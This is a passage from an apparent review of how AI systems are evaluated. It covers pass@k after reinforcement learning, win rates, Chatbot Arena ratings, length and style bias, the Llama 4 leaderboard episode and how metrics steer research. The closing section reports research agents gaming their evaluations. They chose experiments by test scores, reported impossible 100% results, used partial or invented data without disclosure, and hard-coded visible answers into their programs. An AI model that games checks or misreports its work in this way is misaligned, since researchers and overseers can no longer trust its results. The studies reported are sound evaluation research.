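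*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how the curves can cross. Training may push the success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 10% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 1%. Pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.48, but pass@16 falls from 0.91 to 0.57. At large k, nearly all the failures come from the hardest problems, so small changes in the success rates on those problems affect pass@k more than large gains on the others.

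Those rare successes are easy to lose because they may never occur during training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the original model solved only occasionally. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and training uses eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time. The model may then settle on a wrong approach before a correct attempt earns a reward.

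The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from problems that the original model never solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) set aside the problems that a model hadn't solved in 256 attempts and tested them again during training. Some became solvable, although as training went on the model lost more and more of the problems it could solve before. The paper takes this as proof that RLVR adds abilities. But a model can fail 256 times on a problem that it has a small chance of solving. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 would include a success 23% of the time with no training.

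A second experiment in the same paper doesn't have this weakness. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The trained model beat the original on difficult tests at 256 attempts. Because the experiment compares the two models on whole benchmarks, lucky successes on a selected group of problems can't explain the improvement. The result shows that training doesn't have to reduce the number of problems a model can solve, and that the choice of training examples matters.

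*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theorem that shows how Yue and Liu could both be right about the models they tested. If training has lowered the success rate on hard problems that the original model rarely solves, the original must overtake the trained model at large k. Otherwise, the trained model can stay ahead.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar middle position as the current consensus. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds fairly often, and may produce new abilities near the limit of its competence. Pass@k alone can't show whether an ability is new, because no finite number of failures can distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one. The distinction matters little in practice to someone who can make only a few attempts. For them, a model that solves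 a problem once in 10,000 tries is hardly more useful than one that never does, and training that raises the rate to one in two makes the problem solvable.

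## Win rates in comparisons of chatbots

Exact match and pass@k need an answer key or a set of tests. A request for a wedding speech or for advice about a landlord has neither, so developers often score chatbots by preference. A person or an LLM judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A chatbot's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare a chatbot with a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Both answer the same 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

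Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, compares chatbots by visitors' votes. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The research organisation LMSYS first ran the site, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### Turning votes into ratings

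A plain win rate depends on the opponents, since a mediocre model can win most of its comparisons if it mainly meets bad ones. Arena corrects for this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares Arena's use of it with the original purpose, ranking sports teams. Each chatbot gets one number for its strength. The difference between two strengths gives the probability that one chatbot beats the other, by the formula that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their reward model for summaries. A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Arena then converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, R, on which

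probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1527 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 in the third week of November 2026. With a 24-point lead, Gemini should win 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)), or 53%, of the votes for one or the other. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

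The model also predicts results for pairs of chatbots that have never been compared. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. That prediction fails if C is good at the requests that A handles badly, because a single number per chatbot can't represent this.

A vote also doesn't show why the voter preferred an answer. A vote from someone who liked the layout counts as much as one from someone who checked the arithmetic, so anything that makes answers more appealing will raise a chatbot's rating.

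### Longer answers

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a chatbot could raise its win rate on AlpacaEval by writing longer answers. They told several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and changed nothing else. The columns marked "corrected" show the win rates adjusted for length.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
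|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

A one-sentence instruction changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by more than 40 points. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 were level under the standard prompt, but Claude would have led by almost nine points if its developers had asked for detailed answers and GPT-4's had not.

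The correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers were the same length. For each model, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term represents the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. Because tanh flattens out, the first few hundred extra words raise the predicted chance of winning more than the next few hundred do. Setting the length difference to zero and recalculating the probabilities gives the *length-controlled win rate*.

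The correction moved GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers averaged only 1,140 characters, up 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of the open model Mistral that the company Snorkel had trained on preferences averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. The models that fell the most were generally open models with this kind of training. Dubois and colleagues thought that their developers might have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, since AlpacaEval was a natural target for them.

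Across 38 models, correcting AlpacaEval for answer length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The increase suggests that the LLM judge had favoured length more than people did. It can't show that the correction removed the effect of length, because Arena's voters also like long answers.

The corrected win rate remained somewhat sensitive to length. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise still lowered its score by eight points, although part of that drop may be fair if the short answers left out something useful. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved another model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length.

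The correction also created a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the regression attributed the defeats to shortness, the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Limiting the size of the length term lowered this to 12.2%. In the same year, other researchers got a high win rate from an LLM judge by giving the same reply to every question, though it answered none of them.

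### Which judge

A judge may also prefer its own answers. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges, always with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the baseline.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus's answers | Mistral Large's answers | GPT-4's answers (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

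Claude scored itself about three points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, and gave the other three models lower scores than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral scored itself almost 13 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo scored it, but it gave every other model a higher score too. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude and Mistral both rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. Self-preference was therefore real but too small to change the order of these models, which differ widely in quality, though it could easily change the order of two models of similar quality.

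More fundamentally, judges' preferences may not track any other qualities that developers want. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared these preferences with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves and found no correlation. So a training method that raises a model's win rate may leave those other qualities unchanged.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In 2024 LMSYS faced complaints that the small model GPT-4o mini ranked too high and Anthropic's Claude models too low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) responded by adding four terms to the Bradley–Terry fit, for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is relative to the total:

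(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The program jointly estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and how strong each model would be if the answers had the same style.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the features were normalised in the usual way, so that one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models, an advantage of 43 rating points.

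| Model | Rank by votes | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The complaints had some basis, but the adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the true one. Working through a maths problem step by step makes an answer longer and often more accurate, and the regression may attribute the whole benefit to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The list of features to adjust for is also open-ended. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone after recent models had become more expressive.

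### Llama 4 in April 2025

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its new open models, advertised a second-place Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. People could download only a different version, and testers soon noticed that it performed differently.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

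heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the model's name there included the word "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

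With style control, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain a small part of the gap between second place and 32nd. The rest may reflect charm that the four features don't capture, or better answers to the kind of request people make on Arena. Ratings can't separate the two. The downloadable model also did better elsewhere than its Arena rank suggests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists it as 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks.

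### The best of 27

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested at least 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. Developers could see each variant's rating and publish only the one they liked. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

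Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if the variants are all equally good, for the same reason that the winner of a noisy leaderboard tends to be lucky. If the variants' measured ratings are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected highest rating of n variants = μ + c_n × σ

where c_n is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Suppose a developer submits 27 copies of one model, and the limited number of votes gives each rating an error of 10 points. The best copy will on average appear 20 points better than it is.

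Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. A gap of 17 points between two copies is unremarkable when each margin is about 20 points. But this doesn't answer the criticism that a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from luck.

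The size of the effect is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its main text. By the formula above, the first figure requires a σ of 65 and the second a σ of 27. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the formula gives a gain of 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points, for 50 tests.

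Even 11 points would have lifted Claude Fable 5.2 from seventh to third in November 2026. LMArena argued that the gain fades as new votes arrive after the release, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. It also argued that any lasting gain comes from a better model, and that it is good to help developers find their best model.

This argument holds for luck, but variants also differ in how well they suit Arena's voters, and σ includes those differences. If a developer picks the variant with the most agreeable style, that variant will also come out ahead in fresh votes, but it may be no better at anything else.

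Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to the votes and requests. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the result doesn't directly show what would happen with human voters.

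### The rules after 2025

LMArena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, but it promised changes. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A developer that wants a score published at an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A rating based on votes from before the release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had almost disappeared from the comparisons, while the official list had only 47.

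These rules would have kept the experimental Llama 4 off the leaderboard. However, developers may still test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw a model, so they can choose the variant that voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time.

### What voters are good for

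Preference ratings have advantages over fixed tests. The requests come from people who want an answer, and new ones arrive every day, so a developer can't succeed by memorising an answer key. Voters don't know which company they are voting for. Anyone can add a kind of request that no test designer thought of. Singh and colleagues accept that Arena filled a gap when multiple-choice exams no longer resembled what people did with chatbots. The organisers have also released a lot of data, including the 100,000 votes announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), and critics have used these releases to find the site's faults.

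People's choices between two answers also seem to be steadier over time than their ratings of a single answer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

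People had become harder to please but still preferred the same models. A developer who tracked only the complaints would have concluded that an unchanged model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues calculate that, across the whole site, a typical model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one of May 2023, a gap of about 220 rating points, but "both are bad" made up about a fifth of the votes in both months. These results support using comparisons instead of absolute scores, though a constant preference for long answers would produce equally stable comparisons.

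### Arena in late 2026

Laboratories now use Arena during development as well as for publicity. Arena says on its website that companies submit unreleased models under codenames, and that votes can influence which variants they release. This is sensible market research for a company that sells a chatbot to the public, but it also means that a model may have been chosen for release partly because of the same ratings later used to rank it.

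In the November ranking, the top ten models were within 26 points of each other, so the first would be expected to win only about 54% of its votes against the tenth. IT之家 cautions that the ratings reflect users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability, and treats differences within the margin of error as ties.

Newer models don't always rate higher. A week before that ranking, IT之家 had reported Claude Opus 4.8 in 27th place, while the older Opus 4.6 was in the top eight. This may be because all of these models handle many everyday requests easily, so voters choose by the style of the answers. Tests of difficult technical work are more useful to a buyer who needs a model for that work.

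In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to its regression to correct for each bias, as LMSYS had done for length.

In June Arena opened a separate leaderboard for agents, which uses records from tasks, such as whether users download the files or express disapproval. Its steerability score at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit. In September Arena changed the score to cover every turn of the conversation that it could judge.

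## How metrics steer what researchers and research agents work on

A metric could determine who leads a scoreboard without changing what anyone works on. The ideal test of whether metrics steer research would give similar groups of researchers the same problem, score them with different metrics and compare their work several years later. That would be hard to do with a whole field, so most of the evidence consists of counts of published papers, interviews and arguments about incentives. ImageNot comes closest to this test, but it replaced ImageNet's images and kept the same metric.

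A metric could influence research at several points. During development, researchers drop ideas that don't raise the score. They may have dropped work on syntax, for example, because it didn't improve BLEU scores. At publication, reviewers may reject papers that don't beat the best previous result. And if nobody measures a property such as cost, fairness or robustness (how well a system copes with unusual inputs), few people may work on it. These effects need different evidence. For example, we can't learn which ideas researchers dropped before writing a paper by counting the metrics in published papers.

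### The metrics that papers report

In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec and colleagues (2020) analysed results from 3,867 papers on 2,298 benchmark datasets. The results came from Papers with Code, a website where volunteers recorded scores from published papers. For 77.2% of the datasets, the site listed only one kind of metric. Accuracy was the most common metric, used for 38% of the datasets, and it was the only metric for 83.1% of those. BLEU, a translation metric, was the only metric for 80.2% of the datasets that used it, close to the share in a survey of 769 translation papers. Some papers probably reported more metrics than the volunteers entered, so these figures may overstate the reliance on a single metric.

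Accuracy alone can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Program A labels everyone healthy. Program B finds 40 of the 50 sick patients but also flags 95 healthy ones. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of a program's accuracy on the sick patients and its accuracy on the healthy ones.

| Program | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
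|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 50% |
| B | 89.5% | 85% |

A developer who kept only changes that raised accuracy would throw B away. Blagec and colleagues found that researchers rarely used the alternative metrics proposed for such cases. It's therefore plausible that developers discarded some good methods, but the study didn't look for any.

Yang and colleagues' later survey of text generation shows that researchers can change their metrics quickly. Fewer than 1% of papers used LLM judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers to 43% over the period they studied. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human ratings. BLEU remained the most common automatic metric even for dialogue, where a good reply may share no words with the reference. Researchers mostly added new methods to the old ones, and they seem to have chosen their methods for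 convenience at least as much as for proven validity.

### Concentration on a few datasets

Another study of Papers with Code often appears in arguments about metrics, although it measured the use of datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined 26,691 papers from 133 task communities, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If a community has n datasets and x is the number of times papers use each one, then

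Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n² × average x)

The researchers multiplied this by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. If one of four datasets gets 70% of the use and the others get 10% each, the corrected figure is 0.60, which was also the median for the task communities in 2020. After allowing for each community's size and age, the researchers estimated that the figure rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a weaker trend in language research.

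Many popular datasets were made for a different task from the one they are used for. In more than half of the computer vision communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data made for another task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset built for that purpose. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use on Papers With Code. This could give those institutions influence over the research agenda, but Koch and colleagues say they didn't test whether it does. The trend they found toward using fewer datasets is also only a correlation. Researchers might converge on a dataset because it is prestigious, because it is good, or because nobody else can afford to make one as large.

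Evaluation can also be too scattered. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 papers on models pretrained on satellite and other images of the Earth, and found that the papers used 401 benchmarks. Of the 143 papers they could compare, 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Even papers that apparently ran the same test sometimes reported different scores. For the model CROMA, two papers reported 30.1 and 62.2 on mapping cashew plantations, using a metric of how well predicted and true areas overlap. Most repeated results agreed closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points, but 47 of 252 differed by at least five points.

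The Gini coefficient for these papers was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 that had worried Koch and colleagues. Yet the three most popular benchmarks accounted for only 10.6% of the evaluations. A long list of rarely used datasets can produce a fairly high Gini coefficient even when a field has no common test, so the coefficient alone can't show whether the field's evaluations are too concentrated or too scattered.

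Researchers have also been making many more benchmarks since 2021. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) estimates that benchmark papers rose from 10.07% of its sample in 2022 to 18.16% in the part of 2025 it covers. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022. But making more benchmarks doesn't guarantee wider use. The communities in the 2021 study were already creating many datasets that few people adopted.

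### Benchmarks and the rise of deep learning

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarking helped turn artificial intelligence into a *monoculture*, a field devoted to one approach, in this case building ever larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people, including former DARPA officials and researchers at companies and universities. They also searched 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, for terms connected with five approaches to machine learning.

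Publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Publications on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

Koch and Peterson argue that if a result counts as important only when it beats the best score, the safest project for a researcher's career is a small change to the method that already holds the record. A new approach usually scores poorly for years, while thousands of people have already tuned the leading one. Benchmarks also favoured methods that improve reliably with more data and computing power, because most leaderboards didn't account for the cost of either.

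The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Researchers had learned to train networks on graphics processors, large datasets had become available, and technology companies had begun to invest heavily, all of which Koch and Peterson include in their account. Deep learning may also have taken over mainly because it worked better. Koch and Peterson's data can't separate the metric's influence from these causes, because they all arrived together. In satellite research, pretrained networks spread quickly without any agreed ranking, which slightly weakens the case for the metric, though that field may have copied neighbouring fields that had one.

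*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats the monoculture argument in a review of problems with AI evaluation. It also lists downsides that accuracy doesn't measure, including privacy violations, harm to underpaid data workers and energy use. It doesn't provide a new test of whether benchmarks caused the shift.

### What reviewers reward

Koch and Peterson report that a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at major machine learning conferences. Their evidence is historical. A direct test would need to compare submissions, including rejected ones, that were otherwise equally good but differed in whether they beat the record. None of these studies had such data.

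You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a mathematical model instead. In it, reviewers check a paper thoroughly with probability q and learn its true value, T. Otherwise they rely on a proxy, such as a small gain on a benchmark, which equals T plus a random error. If r is the variance of that error divided by the variance of T, the paper gives

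correlation between review score and true value = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

With half of the papers checked and r equal to 1, the correlation is 0.89. But squaring 1 − q treats every review as a blend of checking and guessing. In the model, each paper is either checked or guessed at, so the term shouldn't be squared. The correlation then falls to 0.82, which makes the problem somewhat worse than You and colleagues calculate.

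They also ask how a researcher would divide their effort. If e is the share spent on solid work, the researcher maximises

payoff = f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

where f is the return on solid work and γ is the return on improving the proxy. Suppose f(e) = e − e²/2 and reviewers check half of the papers. The best choice is e = 1 − γ/2. When γ is 0.8, the researcher spends 60% of their effort on solid work. When better tools raise γ to 2, they spend none.

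This model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it leaves out curiosity, pride and the wish for a good reputation. But it does identify what matters, which is how easily other people can check a claim, and this partly supports using benchmarks. You et al. think ImageNet made claims about image recognition easier to verify until the scores approached their ceiling and people learned to game them.

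### What leaderboards leave out

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, used economics to compare what a leaderboard rewards with what the users of a language model want. A leaderboard rewards a gain in accuracy only if it moves the model up the ranking. A user benefits from any gain, but is worse off if the model is slow or needs a lot of memory or electricity. In one of their examples, a simple model scores 78%, a somewhat better one 81%, and a very large one 92%. Many users might prefer a small model that scores 85%, but that model wouldn't top the leaderboard.

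Metrics can similarly fail to reward robustness and fairness. Most leaderboards rank two models with the same average score equally, even when one works much worse for a particular group of people.

The paper is an opinion piece, and it includes evidence against the strongest version of its own argument. Researchers built models that were cheaper to run even though leaderboards didn't reward them for it. DistilBERT is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and keeps 97% of BERT's performance on language tasks. People who run models have a reason to want lower costs whatever a leaderboard rewards. They are less likely to push for fairness, because the person a biased model treats badly often isn't the one who chose it. This suggests that leaving a property off a leaderboard does the most damage when the people harmed lack money or influence.

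Koch and Peterson note that early machine learning papers often included a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. These curves showed when a method learned well from little data, but tables of final accuracy largely replaced them and hid that advantage. *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018) likewise listed efficient use of data and computing power among the qualities that researchers neglected because they weren't measuring them.

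*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning over long periods. It suggests that AI systems may still be bad at this partly because strong benchmarks for it don't exist. The causes could also run the other way, since it is hard to build a useful test for a skill that no system has yet, and hard to make progress on it.

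Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed that leaderboards require developers to report model size, speed and energy use, and let each visitor choose the weights. They preferred this to replacing accuracy with another single formula because users have different priorities. Some leaderboards already reported such figures or limited memory. But reporting a property doesn't guarantee that developers will compete on it. The SNLI leaderboard, for a test of drawing inferences from sentences, listed each model's size, and most entries were still very large.

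### The case for shared scores

Before benchmarks, money and attention went largely to people with the right connections. In the 1960s J. C. R. Licklider, who directed DARPA's early computing work, followed the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Edward Feigenbaum, who benefited, later recalled that students of a few famous researchers were "in" and others weren't. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, later programme managers who couldn't follow the technical work judged it partly by whether the speaker looked nervous.

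Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered when language research was a small community where everybody knew everybody. Developers gave demonstrations, and people judged the work by whether it impressed them. Some interviewees saw benchmarks as a way to organise the field once it had grown too large for this to work.

Shared scores also helped methods that leading researchers disliked. In DARPA's 1987 speech test, BBN entered a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical method that learns from recordings which sounds tend to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". By Koch and Peterson's account, BBN's system narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. That result means little because the two teams' scores weren't comparable, but the statistical approach won clearly the next year against a larger field.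 Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson about the funding drought before these tests. In 1969, a prominent Bell Labs executive had compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

Before 2012, many researchers considered deep learning impractical and theoretically inelegant, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, and perhaps wouldn't have accepted it even by 2023. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, also describes benchmarks as central to recent progress in deep learning.

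Common tests also make progress cumulative, because a newcomer can see what the best method achieves and start from there. Well-funded institutions pay for the data, and everyone else can use it. The satellite models in Corley and colleagues' survey, by contrast, have no shared core of tests, so a reader can't tell which one to build on.

These benefits are compatible with the monoculture argument because the two apply at different stages of a method's development. A benchmark helps an unfashionable method gain attention once it can beat the leader, but does little for one that still needs ten years of work. Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 2000s, and they reached the 2012 contest because a small group kept working on them through years when other methods looked better and strictly following benchmark scores would have meant stopping.

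### Agents that optimise a score

Developers now let AI agents run experiments by themselves. An agent gets a dataset, a scoring program and a file it may edit. It changes the code, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. Researchers can also test how a metric affects the work by starting several agents on the same problem and varying how they are scored, which is hard to do with people.

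Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether such systems report whichever metric flatters them. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can both plan a project, run the experiments and write a paper. The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it before. Each input was a row of coloured shapes, and a program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting it. There were two equally reasonable metrics:

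shape-weighted accuracy = shape counts of correctly classified rows / shape counts of all rows

colour-weighted accuracy = colour counts of correctly classified rows / colour counts of all rows

A row's shape count is the number of different shapes in it, and its colour count is the number of different colours. The researchers put wrong labels on some of the test rows with the highest shape counts, which lowered the first metric more than the second. Wrong labels on the rows with the highest colour counts lowered the second metric more. For a simple baseline program, the gap between the metrics was about three points in one case and five in the other.

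Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the higher score. When the instructions listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, whether or not it was higher. When they listed colour-weighted accuracy first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only shape-weighted accuracy, which was higher each time, but three runs are too few to rule out chance. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead, such as an F-score.

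The systems' clearer fault was in how they chose which experiment to continue or report. The researchers gave the systems five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Developers are supposed to choose by validation results and save the test for the end, so the reversal shouldn't have changed the systems' choice. The figures below are percentages of 200 trials.

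| System | Chose the best experiment | Same, test scores reversed | Chose the worst | Same, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5 | 43.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

"Best" and "worst" here refer to the training and validation results. Both systems used the test scores to select what to report, so those scores would overstate how well the chosen method works. In separate experiments with deliberately mislabelled data, no legitimate method could be expected to score above about 80%, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in two runs. In some runs it used only part of the data or made up its own data, and the finished papers didn't always disclose this.

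These results come from two 2025 systems working on an artificial task, and newer agents may behave differently. They also show that a system can end up with a bad metric by taking the first one on a list, without trying to make its results look better.

### Generalising or memorising

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, compared newer agents on a real problem from their app, which helps people memorise the Quran. Given an imperfect transcript of a recording, a program has to identify the verses recited, divide the transcript between them, and reject the recording if it isn't recitation. The score was the sum of the errors on these three tasks, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

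Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each made three attempts. Each attempt ended after an hour, after 30 experiments, or when progress stopped. In the first study, the agents could see all 258 recordings used for scoring, and the scoring program printed the correct verse numbers whenever an agent made a mistake.

All six attempts arrived at the same general method. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, while Codex went on for up to 30 and got a much better score. Much of Codex's late gain came from writing answers into the program. One version contained a specific garbled transcript and the verse it belonged to. The three Codex programs each contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none. The count included every verse number, so a few could have had a legitimate purpose.

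For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings that the agents couldn't see, and told the agents they had done this. They also stopped printing the right answers and kept each attempt separate from the others.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without the refusal part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

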